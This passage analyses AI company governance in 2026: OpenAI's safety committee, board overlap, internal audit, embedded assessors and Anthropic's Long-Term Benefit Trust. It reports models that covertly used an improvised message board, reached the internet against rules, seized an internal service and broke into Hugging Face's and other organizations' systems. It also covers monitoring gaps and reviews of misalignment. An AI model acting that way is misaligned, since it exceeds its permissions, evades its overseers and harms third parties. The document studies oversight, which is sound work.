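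Christiano's recusal deals with the most obvious conflict, since he will not judge OpenAI's models for the government while overseeing the company. He is giving up all model evaluations, so he will not judge its competitors' models either, and the government loses an experienced evaluator's help in the area he knows best. The recusal does not address any confidential information about other developers that he learned in government, which he will have to keep out of the committee's discussions.

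Financial News reported that he belonged to Anthropic's oversight body until he joined the government in 2024, and that he once lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. These connections make him unlikely to be loyal to Altman, although a critic could ask whether he is impartial about Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

### After the appointment

In October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety employees, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three said they had never given confidential information to anyone outside the company. In an open letter, they appealed to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council as the groups responsible for overseeing safety.

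The appeal tests the limits of the committee's authority. The agreements do not mention dismissals, but they let the committee review safety practices, which could reasonably include rules about when safety researchers may consult outside experts.

On October 29, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the firings. They also asked OpenAI to maintain a pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). It is not publicly known whether the committee ordered that pause, approved it or only heard about it. The lawmakers evidently did not think the committee already provided enough independent oversight.

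### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board. In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, nine of the ten did. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

The table adds Christiano. The committee seats for D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman come from OpenAI's September 2024 announcement.

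| Foundation director | Also on the company's board | On the safety committee | Commercial tie identified by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | No | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | No | Has investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
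| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | No | None |
| Zico Kolter | No | Chair | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | No | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data center fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | None |
| David Vélez | Yes | No | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | No | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Paul Christiano | Non-voting observer | Yes | Joined after the review |

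Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026, when OpenAI was considering a stock market listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Being a customer probably gives a director only a weak reason to favor a risky release, since a bank can wait a few months for a better model and could lose a lot from an unsafe one. A director whose product depends on OpenAI's models has more at stake.

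D'Angelo, who sits on the committee, is in that position. But he also voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so a business tie does not reliably predict how a director will vote.

The overlap between the boards is the bigger problem. A director may spend the morning on the company's board discussing revenue and competitors, then spend the afternoon on the committee deciding whether to delay the model that the revenue depends on. The mission-only rule requires the director to ignore the shareholders' interest in the second meeting, and the memorandum requires annual training on these separate duties, but neither can make the director forget the morning's discussion. Directors on both boards know the company's plans well, which could help them ask better questions, but someone can get this knowledge without sitting on the company's board, as the chair can by observing its meetings.

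If the four earlier members have all stayed, the committee now has five members, three of whom are also on the company's board. Those three could approve a release by ordinary majority vote over the objections of Kolter and Christiano, who could block it only by persuading one of the three.

The agreements required that, by late October 2026, the Foundation have a second director who serves only on its board. Christiano apparently fills that position, since a non-voting observer is not a director of the company. That satisfies Delaware's condition that two directors, including the committee's chair, be outside the company's board.

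California's wording is less clear because it refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). If "current" means in office when the parties signed, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. An attorney general has little reason to insist on this reading, since a new director who has never sat on the company's board is probably more independent.

### The critics' compliance review

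Not For Private Gain published its review of the agreements in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment. Lawyers at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the review, and they regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. One of them, Nathan Calvin, had received a subpoena from OpenAI during its legal fight with Musk. In 2025 he told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee.

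They graded OpenAI fairly leniently for critics. Of the 20 commitments they assessed, they rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight because they found no evidence to the contrary. They found one partly met and one uncertain, and two were not yet due. They marked three as potentially noncompliant and none as definitely broken. They included the power to halt releases among the five compliant commitments because of Kolter's testimony.

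The three possible breaches concern the mission-only rule, the independence of the company's directors and the resources the company gives the nonprofit. The review cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents as evidence of the first. That evidence is indirect, since directors who cared only about the mission could still have failed to prevent an attack.

The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, alleges more specifically that two employees warned months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that executives answered that meeting the release schedule required quick testing. If this is accurate, a launch schedule influenced a safety decision, which the rule seems designed to prevent. But the rule applies to directors, and executives reportedly gave that answer. To establish a breach, critics would need to show that the board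 knew about the tradeoff and accepted it for financial reasons.

OpenAI's board decides for itself which of its directors are independent, meaning free of ties that could compromise their judgment. Altman is the only employee on the board, so it easily has an independent majority if employment is the only test. Critics argue that most directors' business interests should count too.

The review also criticizes the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with safety rules in California and the European Union, as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The newer framework applies mostly to models released to the public, says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. OpenAI may therefore be able to drop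 some promises in the older one more easily, including the advisory group's role in a release.

The OpenAI Foundation gives a more favorable account. It says that it controls the company, that its committee oversees safety at both organizations, and that the attorneys general helped strengthen this arrangement. It described Christiano as independent and said he would challenge prevailing assumptions, which partly answers the complaint about overlapping boards.

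Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial fits this account less well. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may not have been describing the committee. Still, he chairs both boards, and he did not mention the nonprofit's most important power over the company.

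### The first mission report and the planned listing

The agreements require the company to publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. The first was therefore due around the end of October 2026, and had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September. The critics asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when the committee had delayed models and whether it had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. They also wanted the text of the committee's approval right and of the 2024 board resolution.

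They also asked whether the committee's powers would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief told employees would happen in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI had not yet published a plan for this. The agreements provide part of an answer. The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which let it choose the directors. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, the company generally needs its written approval to create other shares that can vote on directors. The committee's power to halt a release does not depend on the Class N shares, and nothing in the memorandum with the California Attorney General ends that power when the company lists.

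A listing could still weaken the committee. The Foundation can give up its Class N shares if its board chooses, and it can agree with the company to change the contract behind the approval right. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be on both sides of that negotiation. They would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but would not need the committee's consent.

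## What overseers are told and who works for them

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but that power is of little use if its part-time members see only what management sends them. Kolter testified that they have often asked for more data, but they can't ask for the results of a test they don't know about, and they are unlikely to ask about a problem nobody has mentioned. Kolter's right to observe the company's board meetings is only a limited help, because management supplies most of that board's information too. OpenAI's 2023 board complained that Altman had misinformed it, a problem that a veto over releases would not have fixed.

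Suppose a committee stops 90% of the dangerous releases it knows enough about to judge, but learns enough in only 40% of cases. It then stops 36% of all dangerous releases (0.9 × 0.4). Perfect judgment would raise that to 40%, while learning enough in 60% of cases would raise it to 54%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a poorly informed committee probably gains more from people who gather information for it than from members with better judgment.

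### Internal audit

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management into "three lines of defense". The teams whose work creates a risk manage it from day to day. Separate risk and compliance teams set limits and check that the first group stays within them. Internal auditors, who report to the board, examine whether both groups are doing their jobs.

At an AI developer, the researchers who train and test models are responsible for managing most of the risk, and safety and security staff check their work. An internal auditor might test whether an alert sent at 2 a.m. reaches someone with the authority to stop a training run. If it doesn't, the auditor tells the directors, even if the head of safety would prefer to fix the problem without telling them.

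Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers of the most advanced models should have internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. Part of his reasoning is that dangerous abilities can emerge unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that developers do not seem to follow best practices for managing risk. Auditors could identify practices that do not work and give directors a more accurate picture of the danger. They could also take reports from whistleblowers, who might not trust their managers.

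Schuett also acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognize bad practices. Capture is a danger because auditors work alongside the people they examine and may later want jobs from them. A board can reduce this risk by choosing the head of audit and setting that person's pay. Finding capable auditors may be harder, because research teams also want to hire people who can judge whether a test environment can contain an advanced model.

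*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what auditors should cover beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information they need, whether they should be employees or outsiders, and how often they should audit. Employees can see secrets that a company would hesitate to show an outside firm, but an outside firm is more independent of the company's managers.

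### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had several warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), except the last, which comes from Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | That team |
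| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it | Responders and on-call staff |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that models had taken control of an internal software service, and took it offline | Leaders of the response, who did not grasp the importance of the message board |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | OpenAI has not named who approved this |
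| July 11–13 | Models broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it | The public |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data | OpenAI staff, who did not yet suspect their own models |
| July 19 | A new alert led responders to start shutting down the tests | Responders |
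| July 20 | OpenAI concluded that its models were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face | The company |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | The public |
| July 24 | A spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the review of the incident | The committee, by this date at the latest |

OpenAI found out about the attack almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its models had obtained and learned that Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this detail. OpenAI learned this eight weeks after the team's observation in May and a week after the break-in ended.

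The June alert is the most troubling of these episodes. Responders worked out that the models were using the service as a message board, but eight days later the leaders deciding whether to restart the tests after the July 5 incident either did not have that information or did not understand its significance. The models were back on the internet the day after the restart.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring addresses only the missed signs. OpenAI already had software for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. People had already noticed the May and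 June warnings, however, and OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

An internal auditor might have caught this in the six weeks between the observation in late May and the restart on July 7. An auditor who visited on one random day a year would have had about a 12% chance of arriving in that period (42 days out of 365), and one who visited once a quarter would have had about a 46% chance (42 out of 91). An auditor could also have asked in March which tests ran without monitoring, or who had to know when a model left its test environment. The answers would have exposed both weaknesses before any model exploited them.

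OpenAI has since set stricter rules. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also defining which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. Its list of changes to incident response does not include a point at which someone must notify the Safety and Security Committee.

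The staff who check the research teams were also changing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that OpenAI had assigned these subjects to senior staff within existing teams. If only Jain has an overview of all this work, the committee may depend heavily on her summary.

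### What the committee knew

No public record shows that anyone told the committee about the models' behavior before the break-in. But the committee keeps its proceedings confidential, and Kolter could have heard about the July 5 outage at a board meeting or from staff. Not For Private Gain said in September that it did not know whether the committee had played any role in these events, or whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier failures to contain models.

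Still, the committee probably did not receive an adequate account before July 7. The leaders of the response did not understand what the message board meant, so they could not have explained it to the directors. Someone more junior would have had to tell the directors directly, and OpenAI has not described a way to do that. The House Democrats' letter alleges that executives heard months earlier that monitoring was inadequate. If that is right, they also had a more general warning that they could have passed on.

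The committee's involvement after the incident is only slightly better documented. The spokesperson's statement on July 24 came three days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The technical report, published on August 26, mentions that the investigation and repairs went through OpenAI's usual safety governance, and describes the Safety Advisory Group and the committee. It doesn't give the date the committee learned of the incident or any decision the committee made about it. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, but it is not publicly known whether the committee asked for this.

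OpenAI also commissioned an outside investigation from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. Their 91-page analysis therefore concentrated on how the models behaved during the attack rather than on why earlier warnings led to no action. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing those warnings, but it is reviewing its own handling of them. A committee overseeing the investigation had good reason to want an outsider to examine those earlier weeks. It is unknown whether its members asked for that or approved the narrower dates.

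### The committee's staff, budget and lawyers

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone specifically to oversee the company or support the committee. The Foundation has hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but as of September 2026 it had no chief executive. The committee may have help that OpenAI has not mentioned.

Under the 2025 agreements, the company must provide the Foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out this support. An arrangement like this saves the charity money but is a poor way to staff an overseer, because employees on loan from the company might have to criticize managers they will work for again. The Foundation could afford to hire its own staff. In March it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year,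 and ten specialists at a generous $1 million each would cost 1% of that.

It is also unclear whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. Separate lawyers would matter if the committee and management disagreed about whether a decision, such as restarting a test, is a safety decision that needs the committee's approval. That depends on a contract between the Foundation and the company, so a lawyer advising both would have a conflict of interest. During the Hugging Face response, the outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike were working for OpenAI. OpenAI's compliance chief and outside counsel deliver the annual training for directors who sit on both boards.

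When Christiano joined the committee in September, he wrote that he hoped to bring it expertise and assistance. He can probably ask better technical questions than most directors, but he is another part-time member and cannot read thousands of test records himself.

### The dismissed employees' letter

The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had worked unusually closely with the information the committee needed. According to their letter, Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

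OpenAI accuses the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information. They reply that they acted within the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was working on it. They deny leaking details of a supposedly less monitorable model design to The Information, a news outlet. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. They also mention rumors about a "shared board-level memo" and say nobody raised that allegation with them before they left.

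The letter's writers had just lost their jobs and were defending themselves, and OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets. Both accounts could be partly right if the rules were vague. OpenAI would then have had grounds to clarify the rules, but weaker grounds to dismiss people for guessing wrong about what they meant.

The dismissals could affect what the committee learns, whoever is right about them. Balesni says he was discussing his work on monitorability with board members and top executives, so some directors were hearing directly from safety staff. If other employees conclude that such contact is risky, the directors will depend even more on formal briefings. The three asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to keep its promise to bring independent evaluators into the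 company. Written rules would help the committee too, especially if they covered how employees can reach it without going through their managers.

### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company, similar to an employee's. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. The update compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. This somewhat overstates the METR staff's independence, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

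On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month, OpenAI set out seven principles for assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these would include time to fix problems before publication. The company announced its first four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organizations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

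The terms vary a good deal, as shown by Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the conditions Mowshowitz quotes.

| Assessor | Task | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad assessment by six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, for four months, examine whether models try to undermine human control | Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
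| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities, but within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior, for six weeks from early December | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
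| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four OpenAI assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

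The July incident shows why these limits matter. The team that noticed something odd in May probably discussed it in messages and conversations before anyone wrote a formal report. An assessor without access to those messages or conversations would have learned of it only if the team was on the approved list or the episode appeared in the records OpenAI had agreed to share. An employee worried about a manager is also unlikely to speak freely if the assessor must tell the company before they talk.

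Redaction is easier to defend because a report could reveal trade secrets or a security flaw that attackers might exploit. Apollo says OpenAI cannot demand a cut just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce can also disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers then know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters, but not what it is.

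Of the assessors, Transluce has the most direct access to the board. It can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its complete, unredacted findings. This is especially useful for internal models, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Transluce could not publish its results on such a model, so the committee might be the only reader outside management. Its members would then need the time and technical help to act on those results.

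Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since its findings mainly serve OpenAI's researchers. It may make the models safer, but it gives directors little information about whether management is handling risks well. METR and Apollo publish reports that directors can read. A board that wants more than the public version has to ask for it or require it in the agreement, as OpenAI did with Transluce.

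### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's first review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what outsiders can add even with modest access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, under an agreement that predated the embedded program.

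Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If safety depends on limited capabilities, the argument for low risk weakens with each more capable model. A director who read only that the risk was low could miss how soon that might stop being true.

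The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic already knew about the examples, because its own staff had written them down. The reviewers added an informed outside judgment and a public warning that the published report gave too favorable an impression. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does discuss limitations of its own, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

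Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication. This is evidence of good faith in one case, but readers cannot tell how a company generally uses a veto, because they never see the reviews it blocks. The terms announced in October are a substantial improvement because they rule out a veto over METR's embedded staff.

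METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, which drew on extensive private data as well as the internal report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A board that hears only management's view on whether a model has crossed such a threshold may not realize that there is a decision to make. Anthropic could redact private information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material.

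A company preparing for an outside review can also discover what it has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had overlooked. It contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. Management did not know about the January incident for about seven months, so it could not have told the directors about it even if they had asked.

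## The power to elect directors at Anthropic

METR's reviewers can tell Anthropic's directors what management has missed, but the directors must be willing to act on it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elected most of them. The trustees' main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors; they do not run Anthropic or ordinarily approve its models. How much this power protects the public depends on whom the trustees choose, how quickly they fill empty seats, and how easily others can bypass them.

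### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust under Delaware common law, which means its trustees serve a goal instead of looking after property for particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren. It shares Anthropic's goal of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Its power comes from a single Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board but carries no claim on profits and no vote on general matters.

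Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time before then to look for weaknesses and redesign it as a trust. The trust's power then grew in stages. Morley and colleagues describe a five-seat board on which the trustees would elect one director at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money.

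Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It said it was waiting because a young company often works best with few people to satisfy, and because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes in an untested design before the trust had its full power. The board has since grown to seven seats. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority on April 14, 2026, about a year before the deadline, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan.

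Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Unlike almost everyone else with influence over Anthropic, they have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company sold them at $83 each, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder had about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at that price. If holding back a model lowered the share price by 1%, a trustee would lose nothing, while each co-founder would lose about $200 million on paper. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but the loss on the rest would still be about $40 million.

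A ban on owning shares does not stop trustees from wanting a future job at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced on January 21 that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees who know that Anthropic might hire them have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even if Cuéllar himself was a demanding trustee until he left. A waiting period of a year or two would weaken that reason.

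### The trustees and directors

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), uses the company's charter and announcements to work out who elected each director. The table shows the trustees and directors as of October 2026, shortly before the listing. Chris Liddell's entry is an inference, because the announcement of his appointment did not mention the trust.

| Member | Position | Background | Who chose them |
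|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chair of the trust | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Anthropic's board, in 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Trustees |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Trustees |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Trustees |
| Vacant since August | Trustee | | |
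| Dario Amodei | Director | Chief executive and co-founder | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Chair of the board | President and co-founder | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director | Venture capitalist | Investors with preferred shares |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director | Runs the drug maker Novartis | The trust |
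| Chris Liddell | Director | Former White House official | The trust |
| Vacant since May | Director | | The trust, once it fills the seat |

Since the listing, the founders' special share has decided elections for the three seats that the trust does not fill.

### What the trustees learn and approve

Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the trust before it takes certain actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes an earlier version of the charter that gave the trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the voting power. The notice itself would not block the deal. If the company gave notice on a Friday evening, the trustees would have until Wednesday evening to get legal advice, meet, and replace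 any directors who supported the deal.

Press accounts differ about how much the trust can block. Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal wrote that it can stop important decisions, in an article published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's registration statement explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the trust blocks decisions mostly through the directors it elects. The trustees cannot order Anthropic to cancel a product, though they can refuse to give up their own share.

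The trustees come closest to decisions about individual models through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under an earlier version, they received reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before Anthropic released it, and the company consulted them on policy changes. Under the current version, they receive the risk report only after management has approved it. They can still use the report to influence the next model, but they have less chance to influence the release it describes.

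As an exception, the trust and the board must both approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk. This judgment is unusually difficult because the trustees would have to understand both Anthropic's models and its competitors'. A company could be right that each of its releases adds little danger, while other companies make the same argument and the industry as a whole becomes much more dangerous.

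The trustees can also influence management by giving advice. They reportedly affected Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organizations. This is the best evidence that the trust has changed a release, but it is hard to know how much credit the trustees deserve, because Anthropic already had strong reasons to be careful with a model that could break into other companies' systems. An executive who already has doubts may welcome a trustee's support, but advice is much less likely to sway management that is determined to go ahead.

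The public hears little from the trustees directly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary of at most two pages from the trust. A regular statement is useful because trustees who become worried can say so there, and readers may notice if they stop writing. It would be more useful if it listed the reviews the trustees requested and how management responded.

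### A disputed release before seven directors

Suppose testers find that a new model could help inexperienced hackers attack hospitals. Management thinks its filters are good enough, and the board votes on whether to hold the model back. The three directors who don't hold the trust's seats, including both Amodeis, support the release.

| Trust's directors | Votes to hold back | Votes to release | Outcome |
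|---|---|---|---|
| Four, all opposed to the release | 4 | 3 | Anthropic holds the model back |
| Four, one of whom supports the release | 3 | 4 | Anthropic releases it |
| Three, all opposed, with one seat vacant | 3 | 3 | Anthropic releases it |

The trust's directors have a majority of one, so they must all agree to win a vote without support from other directors. If each of the four independently has an 80% chance of opposing the release, the chance that all four oppose it is about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If one of their seats is vacant, the remaining three need another director's vote to win.

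Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could therefore have broken the tie in the last case, but he would not have needed to, because a motion to stop a release ordinarily fails on a tie and management already has the authority to launch. His casting vote would have mattered more when the board had to approve something, such as a report based on marginal risk. A 3–3 split would normally mean no approval, but his second vote would have carried the motion to approve the report. The trustees would still have had to approve it separately.

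Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four board seats, resigned in May 2026, probably because of a conflict of interest. The trust's directors had been a majority for only a few weeks. As of October 7, the trust had not replaced him. During those months, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organizations' systems, and it drew up new voting rights for its founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change. The directors may have agreed about all of this, in which case another vote would have made no difference. But the trust is meant to prepare for rare emergencies, and it cannot know in advance when an empty seat will matter.

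The directors elected by the trust owe their duties to the company and don't have to follow the trustees' wishes. Hastings or Narasimhan may honestly conclude that management is right. The trustees can remove a director who sides with management, but few capable people would accept a seat if the trustees did this after every disagreement. The trustees' influence comes mostly from choosing people who will take the danger seriously, which they must do long before they know what the dispute will be.

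### Five classes of shares

The listing left the trust's four seats in place and strengthened the founders' control of almost everything else that shareholders decide.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and insiders including the founders | One per share; together, 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
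| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust, with one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Popular AI notes that the trust's power and the founders' power are not shares of the same vote and should not be added together. The founders' 50.1% decides shareholder proposals and the election of three directors, but it does not count in elections for the trust's seats. Public shareholders have little influence over either kind of vote. The registration statement warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

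The founders can keep this power with a very small stake in the company. According to Lichtenberg, each could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would have about 34 million shares left in total. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, which implies that there are roughly 17 billion shares overall. The founders would then own about 0.2% of the company and still control 50.1% of general votes.

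While all seven founders remain, at least four must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shares. Suppose three founders favor a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A holders split 60–40 in favor, the Class F votes split the same way and the proposal passes. This rule gives public shareholders more influence when the founders are divided.

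The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, as KSL reported. An investor who bought most of the Class A shares at that point would need several annual meetings to replace the directors those shares elect, and would still have no vote on the trust's seats. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That overstates the trust's role if the trustees stay out of daily management, but nobody else would have as much power over the board.

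Employees have a smaller part. In September, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described their special shares as a way to break ties on some corporate issues. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a competitor. Employees understand the technology far better than public shareholders do, and many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. They also depend on its managers for pay and promotion, and most would lose money if a cautious decision lowered the share price.

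### Getting around the trust

The easiest way to bypass the trust does not require abolishing it. The nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can reject the trust's choice for one seat and let employees decide. The director they choose could then form a majority with the founders' three directors.

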